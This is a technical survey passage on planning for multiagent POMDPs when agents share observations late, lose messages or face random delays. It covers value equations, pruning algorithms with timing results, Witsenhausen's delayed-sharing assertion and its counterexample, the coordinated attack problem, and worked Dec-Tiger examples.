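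A designer can still test a policy and then bound how far it falls short of the best one. No team with costly messages can earn more than a team that sees the full state without them, and the fully informed team's value is often easy to compute. On the first map used by Melo and colleagues, the fully informed team earned 5.79, so robots that earned 5.13 were at most 0.66 below the best possible policy, apart from sampling error. On the second map the gap was 1.66, and the comparison can't show how much of it a better communication policy would recover.

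## Observations shared one step late

Most planners for costly messages assume that a message arrives before anyone has to act. On a weak wireless link, a packet may take several attempts to deliver, so agents that wait for each other's messages before acting have to pause at every step. They can avoid the pause by acting immediately while their messages are in transit. In the simplest model of this, messages are free and always arrive intact, but one step late.

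In 2012, Oliehoek and Spaan, in *Tree-Based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication*, named this model the MPOMDP-DC, a multiagent POMDP with delayed communication. It has the same states, actions, observations and rewards as the MPOMDP. At step t, every agent goes through the same routine:

1. It receives the observations and actions that its teammates broadcast at step t − 1.
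2. It makes its own new observation oᵢ.
3. It uses the messages and Bayes' rule to work out the joint belief b for step t − 1.
4. It looks up its next action, which depends on b, on the joint action a that the team took at step t − 1, and on oᵢ.
5. It broadcasts oᵢ and the action it has chosen, and then acts.

The agents therefore always agree on b and a, and each lacks only its teammates' newest observations. The model suits teams that cannot wait for messages before acting but receive them before the action ends.

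### Acting on the newest observation

A team with late messages could also act on the shared information alone. Each agent would choose its action from b and a and save its newest observation for the next step. The team would then behave like a single controller with delayed observations. This is easier to plan for, but no agent could react to what it had just seen.

Oliehoek and Spaan give the example of devices that protect an electricity grid. Solar panels and fuel cells feed power into the grid at many points, so power no longer flows in only one direction and the devices need to coordinate. They exchange sensor readings over a network with known delays. But when a cable fails, the device that detects the fault has no time to wait for the others' readings.

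In the MPOMDP-DC, a device can act on both the shared information and its own latest reading. Using the latest reading may raise the best achievable reward and can't lower it, because the team can still choose any plan that uses only the shared information.

### The value equation

The coordinator method applies directly. The common information can be summarized by b and a, and each agent's private information is a single observation. So a prescription γᵢ assigns one action to each observation agent i might just have made, and a joint prescription γ maps the joint observation o to the joint action γ(o) = ⟨γ₁(o₁), …, γₙ(oₙ)⟩.

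Let Q(b, a) be the expected total reward from some step onwards if the joint belief at that step is b, the team takes joint action a, and it then follows the best plan that the delay allows. At the last step, Q(b, a) = R(b, a). At an earlier step, the team collects R(b, a), and each agent then makes an observation. By the time the agents act again, they all know b and a, but not each other's new observations. The best they can do is agree in advance on one joint prescription for this pair of b and a, which gives

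Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + max over γ of [ Σₒ P(o | b, a) · Q(b′, γ(o)) ],

where b′ is the joint belief after joint observation o. At the first step nobody has observed anything yet, so the team takes the joint action with the highest Q(b₀, a).

The equation for instant sharing has the same components, but its maximum is inside the sum because the agents can choose the best joint action separately for each joint observation. With the delay, a single joint prescription has to cover every joint observation that might occur.

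Choosing that prescription means solving a Bayesian game, a one-off game where each player has private information, called its type, and knows how likely the other players' types are. Here an agent's type is its newest observation, the probabilities are P(o | b, a), and all agents receive the same payoff, Q(b′, γ(o)). In *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis therefore write the value function as Q_BG. They showed in 2007 that it gives the right payoffs for planning with a one-step delay.

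Oliehoek and Vlassis, in *Q-value Heuristics for Approximate Solutions of Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate such a game with an invented problem. Each agent has two possible observations, labelled 1 and 2 here, and two actions, x and y. The four joint observations are equally likely, and the payoffs are:

| Agent 1 and agent 2 observe | x, x | x, y | y, x | y, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
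| 1 and 2 | −0.6 | 4.0 | −1.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 and 1 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | −2.9 |
| 2 and 2 | −1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

With instant sharing, the agents take the best entry in each row, for an average of 3.1. With the delay, the best prescription has agent 2 always choose y, while agent 1 chooses y after observing 1 and x after observing 2. This averages 2.75. When agent 1 observes 1 and agent 2 observes 2, the agents miss the payoff of 4.0, because agent 1 can't tell this case from the one where both observe 1, and there x would earn only 0.6. If both agents ignored their newest observations, the best they could do is always choose x and y, which averages 2.5. (The last figure is calculated from the table and is not in the paper.)

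The game stays the same size however long the team has been running. In the tiger problem, each agent always has nine rules to choose from. A team with no channel also faces a Bayesian game at every step, but each agent's type is then its whole local history, so the number of rules grows very quickly.

Even so, solving such a game is NP-complete. For large games, a planner can improve one agent's rule at a time instead of solving the game exactly, as Nair and colleagues do with whole policies.

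The whole planning problem is still easier than planning without communication. A computer can evaluate the value equation by going through the prescriptions and observations one branch at a time, keeping only a running total at each step. This takes polynomial memory when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, the case that Bernstein and colleagues studied. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because with a single agent the model is an ordinary POMDP. It is therefore PSPACE-complete, as it is with instant sharing. None of these papers gives this argument, but it follows directly from the equation.

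### Why the value function keeps its shape

The joint belief b summarizes the past here because each observation stays private for only one step. Two histories that lead to the same b give the same future probabilities, and all the agents know in full whichever one occurred by the time the team chooses its next prescription. Spaan and colleagues prove by backward induction that two such histories have the same value. This argument does not hold for delays of two or more steps.

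The value function is also piecewise-linear and convex, for almost the same reason as with perfect sharing. With a one-step delay, the planner first chooses a joint prescription γ. For each joint observation o, it can then pick only from the later vectors that start with the joint action γ(o). There are finitely many prescriptions, so Q(b, a) is still a maximum of finitely many linear functions.

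Control theorists knew much of this long before, and call the arrangement a one-step delayed sharing pattern. *Decentralized control of finite state Markov processes* (Hsu and Marcus, 1982) showed how to do explicit dynamic programming for it. The value function in that paper differs from Q_BG, but Spaan and colleagues point out that it is also piecewise-linear and convex. Oliehoek and colleagues, who learned of the earlier work from the reviewers of their 2007 paper, gave a formulation that made the similarity to POMDPs clear and suggested that POMDP algorithms could be reused.

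With an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, a finite set of vectors can approximate the value function as closely as desired but may not represent it exactly. The agents then can't store a prescription for every belief they might reach, so they have to solve a Bayesian game at every step during execution. *Decentralized Stochastic Control in Standard Borel Spaces* (Mrani-Zentar and Yüksel, 2024) shows that the reduction to a centralized Markov decision process also holds for a very general class of problems, including ones with continuous states and actions.

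### What changes in the algorithm

An exact POMDP solver works backwards and builds the vectors for each step from those of the next. For a joint action a and a joint observation o, it first projects each later vector v back by one step:

g(s) = Σ P(o | a, s′) · P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

It then picks one projected vector for each joint observation, adds them up, and adds the immediate reward for a. Doing this for every possible choice of projected vectors produces a huge number of vectors, most of which are not the best at any belief. Incremental pruning, a standard technique, avoids building them all by adding the projected vectors for one observation at a time and removing the useless sums after each addition.

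With delayed messages, the solver can't combine the projected vectors freely. If agent 1 opens the right-hand door when both agents hear the tiger on the left, it must also open that door when it hears left and its partner hears right, because it can't yet tell these cases apart. The tiger problem has 9⁴, or 6,561, ways to assign a joint action to each of the four joint observations, but only 81 are joint prescriptions that the agents can carry out separately.

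Having fewer valid combinations makes the problem harder, because the choices for different observations now depend on each other. The simplest solution, which Oliehoek and Spaan call naive incremental pruning, runs the standard technique once for each joint prescription and merges the results. Its running time is nearly that of a POMDP solver multiplied by the number of joint prescriptions. It also repeats a lot of work, since many prescriptions assign the same joint actions to the first few observations.

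Oliehoek and Spaan avoid some of this repetition by arranging the prescriptions in a tree. Suppose again that there are two agents with actions x and y and observations 1 and 2:

- At the first level, the solver picks a joint action for the case where both agents observe 1. There are four options.
- At the second, it covers the case where agent 1 observes 1 and agent 2 observes 2. It has already fixed how agent 1 responds to 1, so only agent 2's action is open, which leaves two options.
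- The case where agent 1 observes 2 and agent 2 observes 1 also leaves two options.
- When both observe 2, the earlier choices have fixed both actions.

The tree has 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 leaves, one for each joint prescription. The solver combines vectors from the leaves up and prunes at every node, so it handles shared choices together.

Many branches of the tree are identical. Agent 1's response to observation 1 doesn't affect the last two levels, where agent 1 always observes 2. The eight nodes leading into those levels therefore share only four different subtrees. The first of the two new methods, tree-based pruning with memoization, saves time by computing each subtree once, but uses memory to store each result under a label that lists the actions still available.

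The second method, branch and bound, works down from the top of the tree without storing subtrees and tries to discard whole branches. At each node it adds up the vectors chosen so far and completes the sum with an upper bound, computed as if the agents would share the remaining observations instantly. If the result is no better at any belief than the complete vectors already found, the solver skips the branch. This test requires comparing two functions over the whole space of beliefs, rather than two numbers as in ordinary branch and bound.

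All three methods produce the same optimal value function, so Oliehoek and Spaan compare only how long they take. Each of the six test problems has two agents, and the times are in seconds:

| Problem and horizon | Joint prescriptions | Naive pruning | Tree with memoization | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 15 | 81 | 2.54 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| OneDoor, 3 | 256 | 304.72 | 53.64 | 1,546.73 |
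| GridSmall, 2 | 625 | 64.03 | 3.93 | 125.45 |
| MeetingGrid, 2 | 390,625 | 382,093 | 171.07 | 2,689.35 |
| Dec-Tiger with Creaks, 5 | 531,441 | 8,277.32 | 286.53 | 619.25 |
| Box Pushing, 2 | 1,048,576 | 1,832.98 | 132.13 | 6,663.04 |

On MeetingGrid, memoization cut the time from more than four days to under three minutes. It also solved horizons 3 and 4 in 641 and 1,115 seconds, while the naive method ran out of time on both. The number of prescriptions only roughly predicts difficulty. Box Pushing has almost three times as many as MeetingGrid, but the naive method solved it about 200 times faster.

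Branch and bound was slower than even the naive method on OneDoor, GridSmall and Box Pushing. It could discard hardly any branches on OneDoor and Box Pushing, so it gained little from maintaining the bounds. Computing the bound alone took 1,280 seconds on OneDoor and 84 seconds on GridSmall. That computation amounts to solving the problem with instant sharing, so on these two problems memoization solved the delayed version much faster than incremental pruning solved the instant one.

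These exact methods still reach only short horizons on all but the smallest problems. Oliehoek and colleagues had earlier adapted Perseus, an approximate POMDP solver that updates the value function only at a sample of beliefs. With no more than 100 beliefs, it produced the following values:

| Messages arrive | Dec-Tiger, horizon 5 | Dec-Tiger, horizon 10 | Dec-Tiger, horizon 15 | OneDoor, horizon 10 |
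|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 26.80 | 60.29 | 93.59 | 0.140 |
| One step late | 10.68 | 34.59 | 53.16 | 0.0796 |

In OneDoor, two robots must reach their goals without ever being in the same place at once, so one usually has to let the other go first. The approximation seems to lose little value on Dec-Tiger, where the exact values at horizon 5 are 26.81 and 10.68. At horizon 10, a team with no channel earns 15.18, so messages that arrive one step late provide a little over two fifths of the gain that instant messages do.

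### The tiger problem with late messages

Suppose both agents have listened once and one decision remains. Messages that arrive one step late don't help, because each agent has to act before it learns what the other heard. The decision is worth −2, the same as without a channel.

If the agents listen again and decide one step later, each agent knows both sounds from the first round and its own sound from the second. If the first two sounds agree, the agents open the other door together. If they conflict, each agent has only its own second sound to guide it, so the best they can do is listen. The agents act as they would after a free exchange of the first two sounds, so the decision is worth the same 12.815. The delay postpones this benefit by one step and adds a round of listening with a reward of −2. The total reward over all three steps is −2 − 2 + 12.815 = 8.815.

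Oliehoek and Vlassis published the same total for horizon 3, along with the values under other assumptions about what the agents know. The middle column here is direct calculation:

| What the agents know | Value of the third decision | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| Their own sounds only | 9.19 | 5.19 |
| Each other's sounds, one step late | 12.815 | 8.815 |
| Each other's sounds at once | 17.016 | 13.016 |
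| Where the tiger is, from the second step on | 20 | 38 |

In the last row, the agents listen once and then open the treasure door twice.

Agents would earn the same 8.815 if they ignored their newest sounds and acted only on shared information. If the first two sounds pointed to the left and an agent now hears the tiger on the right, it should still open the right-hand door, because left remains the more likely side and its partner will be opening that door too. The same is true at horizon 5. If the agents listen four times and then follow the majority of the six sounds they have shared (listening again if there is a tie), they earn 10.68 by direct calculation, which matches the published optimum.

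Dec-Tiger is therefore a poor test of the main argument for the MPOMDP-DC, that agents should react to what they have just seen. Fast reactions matter more in the electricity grid, where a single device can detect a fault and act on it safely. The timing experiments don't measure how much reward these reactions add, because they don't compare the model with a team that waits for shared information.

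Oliehoek and colleagues suggest that agents could also wait for messages when the value with instant sharing exceeds the value with the delay by more than the penalty for waiting. Before the third decision in the tiger problem, waiting for the second pair of sounds would raise the team's value from 12.815 to 17.016, so the team should wait if the penalty is below about 4.20. Spaan and colleagues later combined the two value functions for channels on which messages sometimes arrive immediately and sometimes a step late.

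### A bound for teams that cannot talk

The delayed value also helps in planning for teams with no channel, because it is an upper bound on their expected reward. Agents who receive each other's observations late can always ignore them and follow the best plan for a team that can't communicate. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), first published in 2008, proves that the value without communication is at most the value with a one-step delay, which is at most the value with instant sharing, which is at most the value when the agents can see the state.

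The multi-agent A* searches described earlier need such a bound. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes how they use it to discard partial plans. For each partial plan, the search adds the bound for the remaining steps to the exact expected reward for the steps already fixed. It drops the plan if the total is below the value of a complete plan already found, so a tighter bound lets it discard more plans.

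According to Oliehoek and Vlassis, a horizon-3 plan for the tiger problem that begins with both agents opening the left-hand door could earn at most 25 if the agents could see the state from the second step on, −4.185 if they shared the sounds they heard instantly, and −19 if they shared them one step late. The best plan without communication earns 5.19, so the first bound is too loose to rule these plans out, but either of the other two is low enough. The difference between instant and delayed sharing matters more for plans that begin with listening, where the bounds are 13.016 and 8.815. At horizon 5 the gap is much wider, with bounds of 26.81 and 10.68.

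The tighter bound takes more work to compute. For each joint history and joint action, the planner has to solve a Bayesian game. With instant sharing, it would only have to look up the best joint action for each observation. The work needed to solve each game doesn't grow with the horizon, but it is exponential in the number of agents and in the number of observations each can make. The number of joint histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and Oliehoek and colleagues found that exact calculation soon ran out of memory. A search can save that work by storing the value function as a set of vectors, or by using a different bound, as RS-MAA* does.

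## Observations shared two or more steps late

With a delay of one step, the agents can discard the history that led to the current joint belief. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen asserted without proof that something similar holds for any fixed delay, but this is false for delays of two or more steps. A correct replacement came in 2011, and it shows why planning gets much harder with each extra step of delay.

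### Witsenhausen's assertion

In Witsenhausen's k-step delayed sharing model, each agent at step t knows everything the team observed and did up to step t − k. Each agent's last k observations and last k − 1 actions are still private. The shared history grows at every step, so a policy that uses all of it soon becomes too large to store. Witsenhausen asserted that the agents lose nothing by replacing the shared history with a belief d, which gives the probability of each state just after the last shared joint action. Each agent would then choose its action using d and its private information.

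This would have preserved a useful property of single-agent planning. The belief d depends on what the agents did and observed, but not on the rules they used to choose their actions. A planner could therefore compute d without knowing the earlier part of the plan. Control theorists call this a separation between estimation and control.

In 1978, Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand proved the assertion for a one-step delay and gave a counterexample with a two-step delay.

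The difficulty comes from actions that the agents have taken but not yet shared. Suppose messages in the tiger problem arrive two steps late, and the only sounds shared so far both came from the left. Under the belief d, the tiger is then on the left with probability 0.97. Agent 1 listened at the previous step. If agent 2 was following a plan to listen too, the tiger is still where it was, but if the plan was to open a door, the problem has reset and the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. Agent 1 may have the same d and the same private history in both cases, so it also needs to know which rule agent 2 was following. With a one-step delay this can't happen, because the agents already know all the past actions.

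The counterexample shows that ignoring those rules can make the team do worse. It starts with two random numbers, x and y, which are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5:

1. At step 1, agent 1 observes x and agent 2 observes y.
2. At step 2, agent 1 observes the sum x + y, and agent 2 chooses a number u.
3. At step 3, agent 1 chooses a number v, and the team pays (x + y − u − v)² + v².

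The other actions don't affect the cost, so the agents set them to zero. By step 3, agent 1 has received y but not u. It can still compute u because it knows the rule agent 2 used to choose u from y. The best v is then half of x + y − u, and the best u is agent 2's estimate of x + y, which is 1.5y. The expected cost is 0.375.

Under Witsenhausen's assertion, agent 1 could use d in place of the shared numbers. But the state that d describes contains only the sum x + y, which agent 1 has already seen. From the sum alone it can't recover y, so it can't work out u either. The best rules are now u = 1.2y and v = 0.2(x + y), and the cost rises to 0.6. (Both costs, and the rules for the restricted case, come from direct calculation.)

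### What the agents have to keep track of

In 1979, Kurtaran suggested a repair that extends d to a belief about the state and the actions not yet shared. He proved that it works at the last step but only sketched the argument for earlier steps. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011), in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, argue that the sketch has a gap. To update Kurtaran's belief, the agents need the rest of the shared history, because the rules that chose their newest actions may have depended on it. The three researchers could neither complete the proof nor find a counterexample.

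Their own solution uses the coordinator method and has two forms. One uses the coordinator's belief β(s, p₁, …, pₙ) over the current state and every agent's private information. Its size stays fixed because the private information never goes back more than k steps. The belief depends on earlier prescriptions, which the coordinator knows because it chose them.

The other form keeps Witsenhausen's d and adds the prescriptions from the last k − 1 steps. Some inputs to those prescriptions have since become common information, so the agents fill them in and keep only the reduced prescriptions. In the tiger problem with a two-step delay, agent 2's prescription at the previous step gave an action for every combination of its last two sounds. Both agents now know the older sound, so the prescription shrinks to two entries, one action for "left" and one for "right". The agents can compute β from d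 and these reduced prescriptions.

With a delay of one step there are no reduced rules to keep, and d alone is enough, as Witsenhausen said. The 2010 conference paper *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, shows that in this case the belief β is d multiplied by the probabilities of the newest observations, so each can be computed from the other.

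For longer delays, decision rules older than k − 1 steps no longer matter once the agents know d. Nayyar and colleagues call this a delayed separation. In the correct solution, agents use the shared data both to estimate the state and to predict what their partners have done since that data was recorded, whereas Witsenhausen's agents would use it only to estimate the state.

All the agents have to adopt the shorter summary together. If agent 2's policy still used the full shared history, agent 1 might need that history to predict agent 2's actions. Nayyar and colleagues point out in their 2012 paper that the result therefore can't be proved by fixing the other agents' policies arbitrarily and studying one agent at a time, which worked for the shared radio channel.

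The summary gets simpler if each agent controls one part of the system and observes that part exactly. The last state that everyone knows and the joint action taken in it then determine d. If there are finitely many states and actions, the coordinator has to plan for finitely many situations instead of a continuous space of beliefs.

### Replacing the past policy with a distribution

A related problem arises in Dec-POMDPs for teams with no communication channel. The value of a decision rule at step t depends on the past joint policy, which consists of all the rules the agents followed before t. Frans Oliehoek showed in 2013 that a planner can replace that policy with a sufficient plan-time statistic, a distribution much like the occupancy state, and extended the result to k-step delays.

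*Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) defines the statistic for a team without communication as a distribution over states and joint observation sequences. Writing φₜ for the past joint policy and ō for the sequence of joint observations so far, it is

σₜ(s, ō) = P(s, ō | b₀, φₜ).

At the start, σ₀ is simply b₀. When the planner adds a joint decision rule δₜ, each sequence ō leads to a joint action a = δₜ(ō), and the statistic becomes

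σₜ₊₁(s′, ōo) = Σₛ P(o | a, s′) · P(s′ | s, a) · σₜ(s, ō),

where ōo is the old sequence followed by the new joint observation o. If two past policies lead to the same σₜ, the remaining problem is the same after both, and the planner can discard the one that has earned less so far. The agents themselves still need their own observations to act.

Actions don't appear in σₜ because a deterministic policy determines them from the observations. If the agents can randomize, the distribution has to cover actions too. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) uses this version and proves it is also sufficient when the two players are opponents.

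With a k-step delay, the planner can condition on the shared history, so the distribution only has to cover the current state and the last k joint observations. This distribution is the belief β without the redundant actions.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* models the delay forward from step t. The joint history at that step takes k steps to reach every agent. Meanwhile, the agents follow a joint policy q that they have already fixed, which can respond to private observations but not to that joint history. The value Q_k therefore depends on both the joint history and q. It is the sum of the reward expected during the next k steps, which q determines, and the reward expected after that, which the team can still influence.

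The same paper proves that Q_k is never lower than Q_k₊₁, because a team with the shorter delay can hold back each message for one more step and act as if the delay were longer. The proof works backwards from the final steps of the problem, where neither team can make use of new messages and the two values are therefore equal if the agents follow the same policies. The values for longer delays are thus upper bounds on the value for a team with no channel. Increasing the delay gives a bound that is at least as tight but takes more work to compute.

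### The tiger problem as the delay grows

Suppose both agents have listened three times and one decision remains. The belief β needs an entry for each of the two states and each combination of unshared sounds, so it has 2 × 4ᵏ entries. As before, an agent with k unshared sounds has 3 to the power 2ᵏ prescriptions. Direct calculation gives these values for the decision:

| Delay in steps | Entries in β | Joint prescriptions | Value of the decision |
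|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 18.68 |
| 1 | 8 | 81 | 17.02 |
| 2 | 32 | 6,561 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 128 | 43,046,721 | 10.80 |

With a delay of two steps, the agents share only their first pair of sounds. If those agree, which happens with probability 0.745, both agents open the door opposite the sounds regardless of what they have heard since, and the decision is worth 17.89. If the first sounds conflict, each agent opens a door only if its two private sounds agree, which is worth 9.19. The weighted average is 15.67. The agents therefore sometimes act on private evidence, which they had no reason to do when messages were one step late.

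With a delay of three steps, no shared observation has arrived by the time the agents decide whether to open a door. Each agent opens one only if it heard the tiger on the same side all three times, as it would without a channel. In general, once the delay reaches h − 1 steps, no shared observation arrives in time to affect a decision, and the problem is an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

The count of prescriptions leaves out each agent's own unshared actions because a deterministic plan makes them redundant. With a delay of two steps, treating them as extra inputs would give each agent 12 private histories instead of four, and 531,441 prescriptions instead of 81.

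The complexity class changes only when the delay can grow with the horizon. For any fixed k, a single prescription has polynomially many entries, so the argument for a one-step delay still applies, and the problem is PSPACE-complete for horizons shorter than the number of states. If k may be as large as h − 1, even writing down one prescription can take exponential space, and the problem is NEXP-complete, like the general Dec-POMDP problem. Problems with a fixed k can still be hard to solve in practice, as the increase from 6,561 to 43 million prescriptions shows.

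### Solving problems with longer delays

Nayyar and colleagues solve Varaiya and Walrand's example by hand with their dynamic program and recover the known optimal rules. POMDP algorithms can in principle solve larger problems, as they can wherever the coordinator method applies. An exact solution for a team without communication is also exact when the delay is so long that no shared observation arrives in time to affect a decision. For example, the optimal Dec-Tiger plan for horizon 12 is optimal for any delay of 11 steps or more. Results for intermediate delays are harder to find.

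A newer exact solver, RS-SDA* by Al-Husseini and colleagues, could fill in some of these gaps. They prove that k-step delayed communication is a special case of their semi-decentralized model, so the solver applies to it. Their benchmarks, however, test agents that lose and regain the ability to share information, rather than agents with a constant delay.

Control theorists are still looking for simpler equations. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) notes that static team theory, developed for problems where no agent's action affects what another observes, has worked for one-step delays, but that extending it to arbitrary delays "remains a challenge", mainly because of Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample.

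Charalambous and Stavrou, in *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns*, object that existing solutions for longer delays make the value function depend on the agents' strategies instead of just their actions. They rewrite the problem so that all observations are independent random noise, and correct for this by weighting each outcome by its likelihood in the real system. Each agent then tracks a weighted distribution over the current state and the other agents' private information. Because this distribution doesn't depend on the agent's own strategy, each agent has a standard dynamic program.

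But that program still includes the other agents' strategies, which the method holds fixed, so the method guarantees only person-by-person optimality, the kind of local optimum that Nair and colleagues' search finds. In the tiger problem, such a plan can fall short of the best joint plan. If the delay is again two steps and the first shared sounds both came from the left, one possible plan is for each agent to open the right-hand door unless its two private sounds both came from the right, in which case it listens. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own rule, and the decision is worth 17.54, but it would be worth 17.89 if both agents always opened the right-hand door. (This is also direct calculation.) The difference is small here, but person-by-person optimality doesn't limit how large it can be.

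Liu and Zhang's approximation guarantee for discarding old shared observations assumes that the coordinator's belief doesn't depend on past policies. With a delay of two or more steps, this is true of d but generally not of β, so the guarantee doesn't apply as it stands. An algorithm could shorten the history behind d and keep the reduced rules from the last k − 1 steps in full. In the tiger problem, those rules have 81 possible combinations when k is 2 and 531,441 when k is 3, so this approach too would be practical only for short delays.

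## Messages that are lost or arrive after a random delay

With a fixed delay, every agent can tell from the clock which observations its partners have received. The clock isn't enough if the channel can lose messages or hold them up at random. What the team can achieve then depends on who finds out what happened to each message. There are three cases:

- Both agents know whether a message arrived. The receiver returns an acknowledgement that always gets through, so a missing acknowledgement tells the sender that the channel lost the message.
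- Only the receiver knows. It expects a report at every step and notices when none comes, but the sender learns nothing.
- The message is merely late. The agents keep resending until everything has arrived, so no observation disappears for good, but nobody knows in advance how long this will take.

In the first case, the messages that arrive become common information and the coordinator method applies. The failed exchanges in Sudhakara and colleagues' model are an example, because both agents see the failure. In the second case, a message can arrive without becoming common information. In the third, the agents share everything up to their last complete exchange, provided they all know it was complete.

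### Why more acknowledgements don't help

Sending acknowledgements over the same unreliable channel cannot fully fix the second case. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why, using a puzzle called the coordinated attack problem.

Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have not yet agreed to attack, and they can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

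General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some procedure guaranteed one after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest number that works. That number is at least one, because the generals have no plan and stay where they are if no messages arrive. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if that message is lost. One fewer delivery would therefore have been enough, which is a contradiction. A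 procedure that rules out a lone attack therefore rules out any attack, even when every message gets through.

The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. To have it, both must know about the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level to this chain. Halpern and Moses prove a general version for channels where it is always possible that no further messages will arrive, and where an agent that hears nothing can't rule out that all its own messages have failed. On such a channel, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. The agents can still have common knowledge of the time, if they share a clock, and of a plan they agreed on before they started.

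This result does not apply when acknowledgements are reliable, because the second condition fails: a sender that gets no acknowledgement by the deadline knows that its message was lost or late. A model in which both agents know what arrived therefore assumes that at least one signal never fails.

The theorem is less damaging for a Dec-POMDP than for the generals, who insist on certainty. A team that maximizes its expected reward can accept some risk that its agents fail to coordinate. How much reward it loses depends on what happens when one agent acts alone.

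### The tiger decision on a lossy channel

Suppose both agents have listened once, one decision remains, and each sends the other the sound it heard. The channel loses each message independently with probability 0.2, so both messages arrive with probability 0.64, exactly one with probability 0.32, and neither with probability 0.04. The values that follow are direct calculations for the stated policies, which may not be optimal.

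If both agents know which messages arrived, they can follow whatever is common. With two sounds in common, they open a door if the sounds agree, and with one they both act on it, even if the receiver heard the opposite. With none they listen. The decision is worth

0.64 × 12.815 + 0.32 × 9.5 − 0.04 × 2 = 11.16.

Without acknowledgements, an agent that receives a report can't tell whether its partner received one too. Under one simple policy, worth 9.31, each agent opens a door only after receiving a report that agrees with its own sound, and listens otherwise. About 24% of the time, one agent opens a door while the other listens. That is acceptable here because two agreeing sounds make the tiger's position 97% certain, and opening a door alone is then worth 5.68 on average. The agents never open different doors, since each opens one only when their sounds agree.

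Neither agent can improve this policy by changing only its own rule. For example, an agent that heard the tiger on the left and received no message can expect 2.58 if it listens and −0.22 if it opens the right-hand door.

A more cautious team might act only when it knows that both messages have arrived, and listen otherwise. This policy has a value of 0.64 × 12.815 − 0.36 × 2 = 7.48. The agents always coordinate their actions, but they earn less than the team without acknowledgements because they don't use a message when only one arrives.

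It is also risky to act as if the channel were better than it is. Suppose that each agent assumes its own message got through and then follows what it takes to be common. An agent that receives nothing will open a door based on its own sound, in the belief that its partner has received that sound and will do the same. The table compares the four policies as the channel gets worse:

| Policy | 20% lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
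|---|---|---|---|
| Both know what arrived and follow what is common | 11.16 | 7.45 | 0.22 |
| Open only on a received, agreeing report | 9.31 | 4.56 | −0.82 |
| Each assumes that its own message arrived | 8.23 | 0.96 | −9.45 |
| Act only when both messages are known to have arrived | 7.48 | 1.70 | −1.85 |

Loss also makes silence less reliable as a message. On a reliable channel, agent 1 can send a message only after hearing the tiger on the left, so that silence means right. This is worth 9.5, excluding message costs. If the channel loses 20% of messages, one silence in six comes from a lost "left". If agent 2 still takes silence to mean right, it then opens the wrong door while agent 1 opens the other, and the policy's value drops to −1.45. The value is 6.1 if agent 1 instead reports either sound and agent 2 listens when nothing arrives. A team that uses silence to reduce message costs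 therefore needs a more reliable channel than a team that reports at every step.

### Exchanges that finish late

If agents resend lost messages, the loss only causes a delay. In 2008, Spaan and colleagues built a planning model for this case, called stochastically delayed communication. It treats each exchange as a single event that eventually gives every agent all the observations.

The model starts from clock time. Let D be the time between two decisions and w the time that agents can wait for messages after observing before they have to act. Let f(x) be the probability that an exchange finishes within time x. Then

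- p₀ = f(w) is the probability that it finishes before the agents act;
- p₁ = f(D + w) − f(w) is the probability that it finishes one step late;
- p₂ = f(2D + w) − f(D + w) is the probability that it finishes two steps late, and so on.

For instance, if agents can make one attempt per step and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, then p₀ is 0.8, p₁ is 0.16 and p₂ is 0.032.

The value of joint action a at joint belief b is a weighted sum,

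Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + p₀F₀(b, a) + p₁F₁(b, a) + p₂F₂(b, a) + …,

where Fₖ is the expected future reward if the next exchange finishes k steps late. Computing the later terms is impractical, because the work grows doubly exponentially with the delay. Spaan and colleagues therefore plan as if every late exchange were exactly one step late:

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + p₀F₀(b, a) + (1 − p₀)F₁(b, a).

F₀ and F₁ are the future terms from the earlier equations for instant sharing and for observations shared one step late, but both now use this mixed Q. The equation is exact if no exchange is more than one step late, that is, if f(D + w) = 1. In the example with one attempt per step, 4% of exchanges are more than one step late.

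Before each decision, the agents have two plans ready. If the exchange finishes in time, they compute the new joint belief and take the best joint action for it. If it doesn't, each agent uses its newest observation to choose an action from its part of the prescription for the previous joint belief.

For example, in the tiger problem, before the first round of listening and with two decisions left, R is −2, F₀ is 12.815 and F₁ is −2. If p₀ is 0.64, listening is worth −2 + 0.64 × 12.815 − 0.36 × 2 = 5.48. Subtracting the −2 for the first round gives 7.48, the value of the cautious policy above. The model counts an exchange as a failure if only one message arrives, so it can't use that message.

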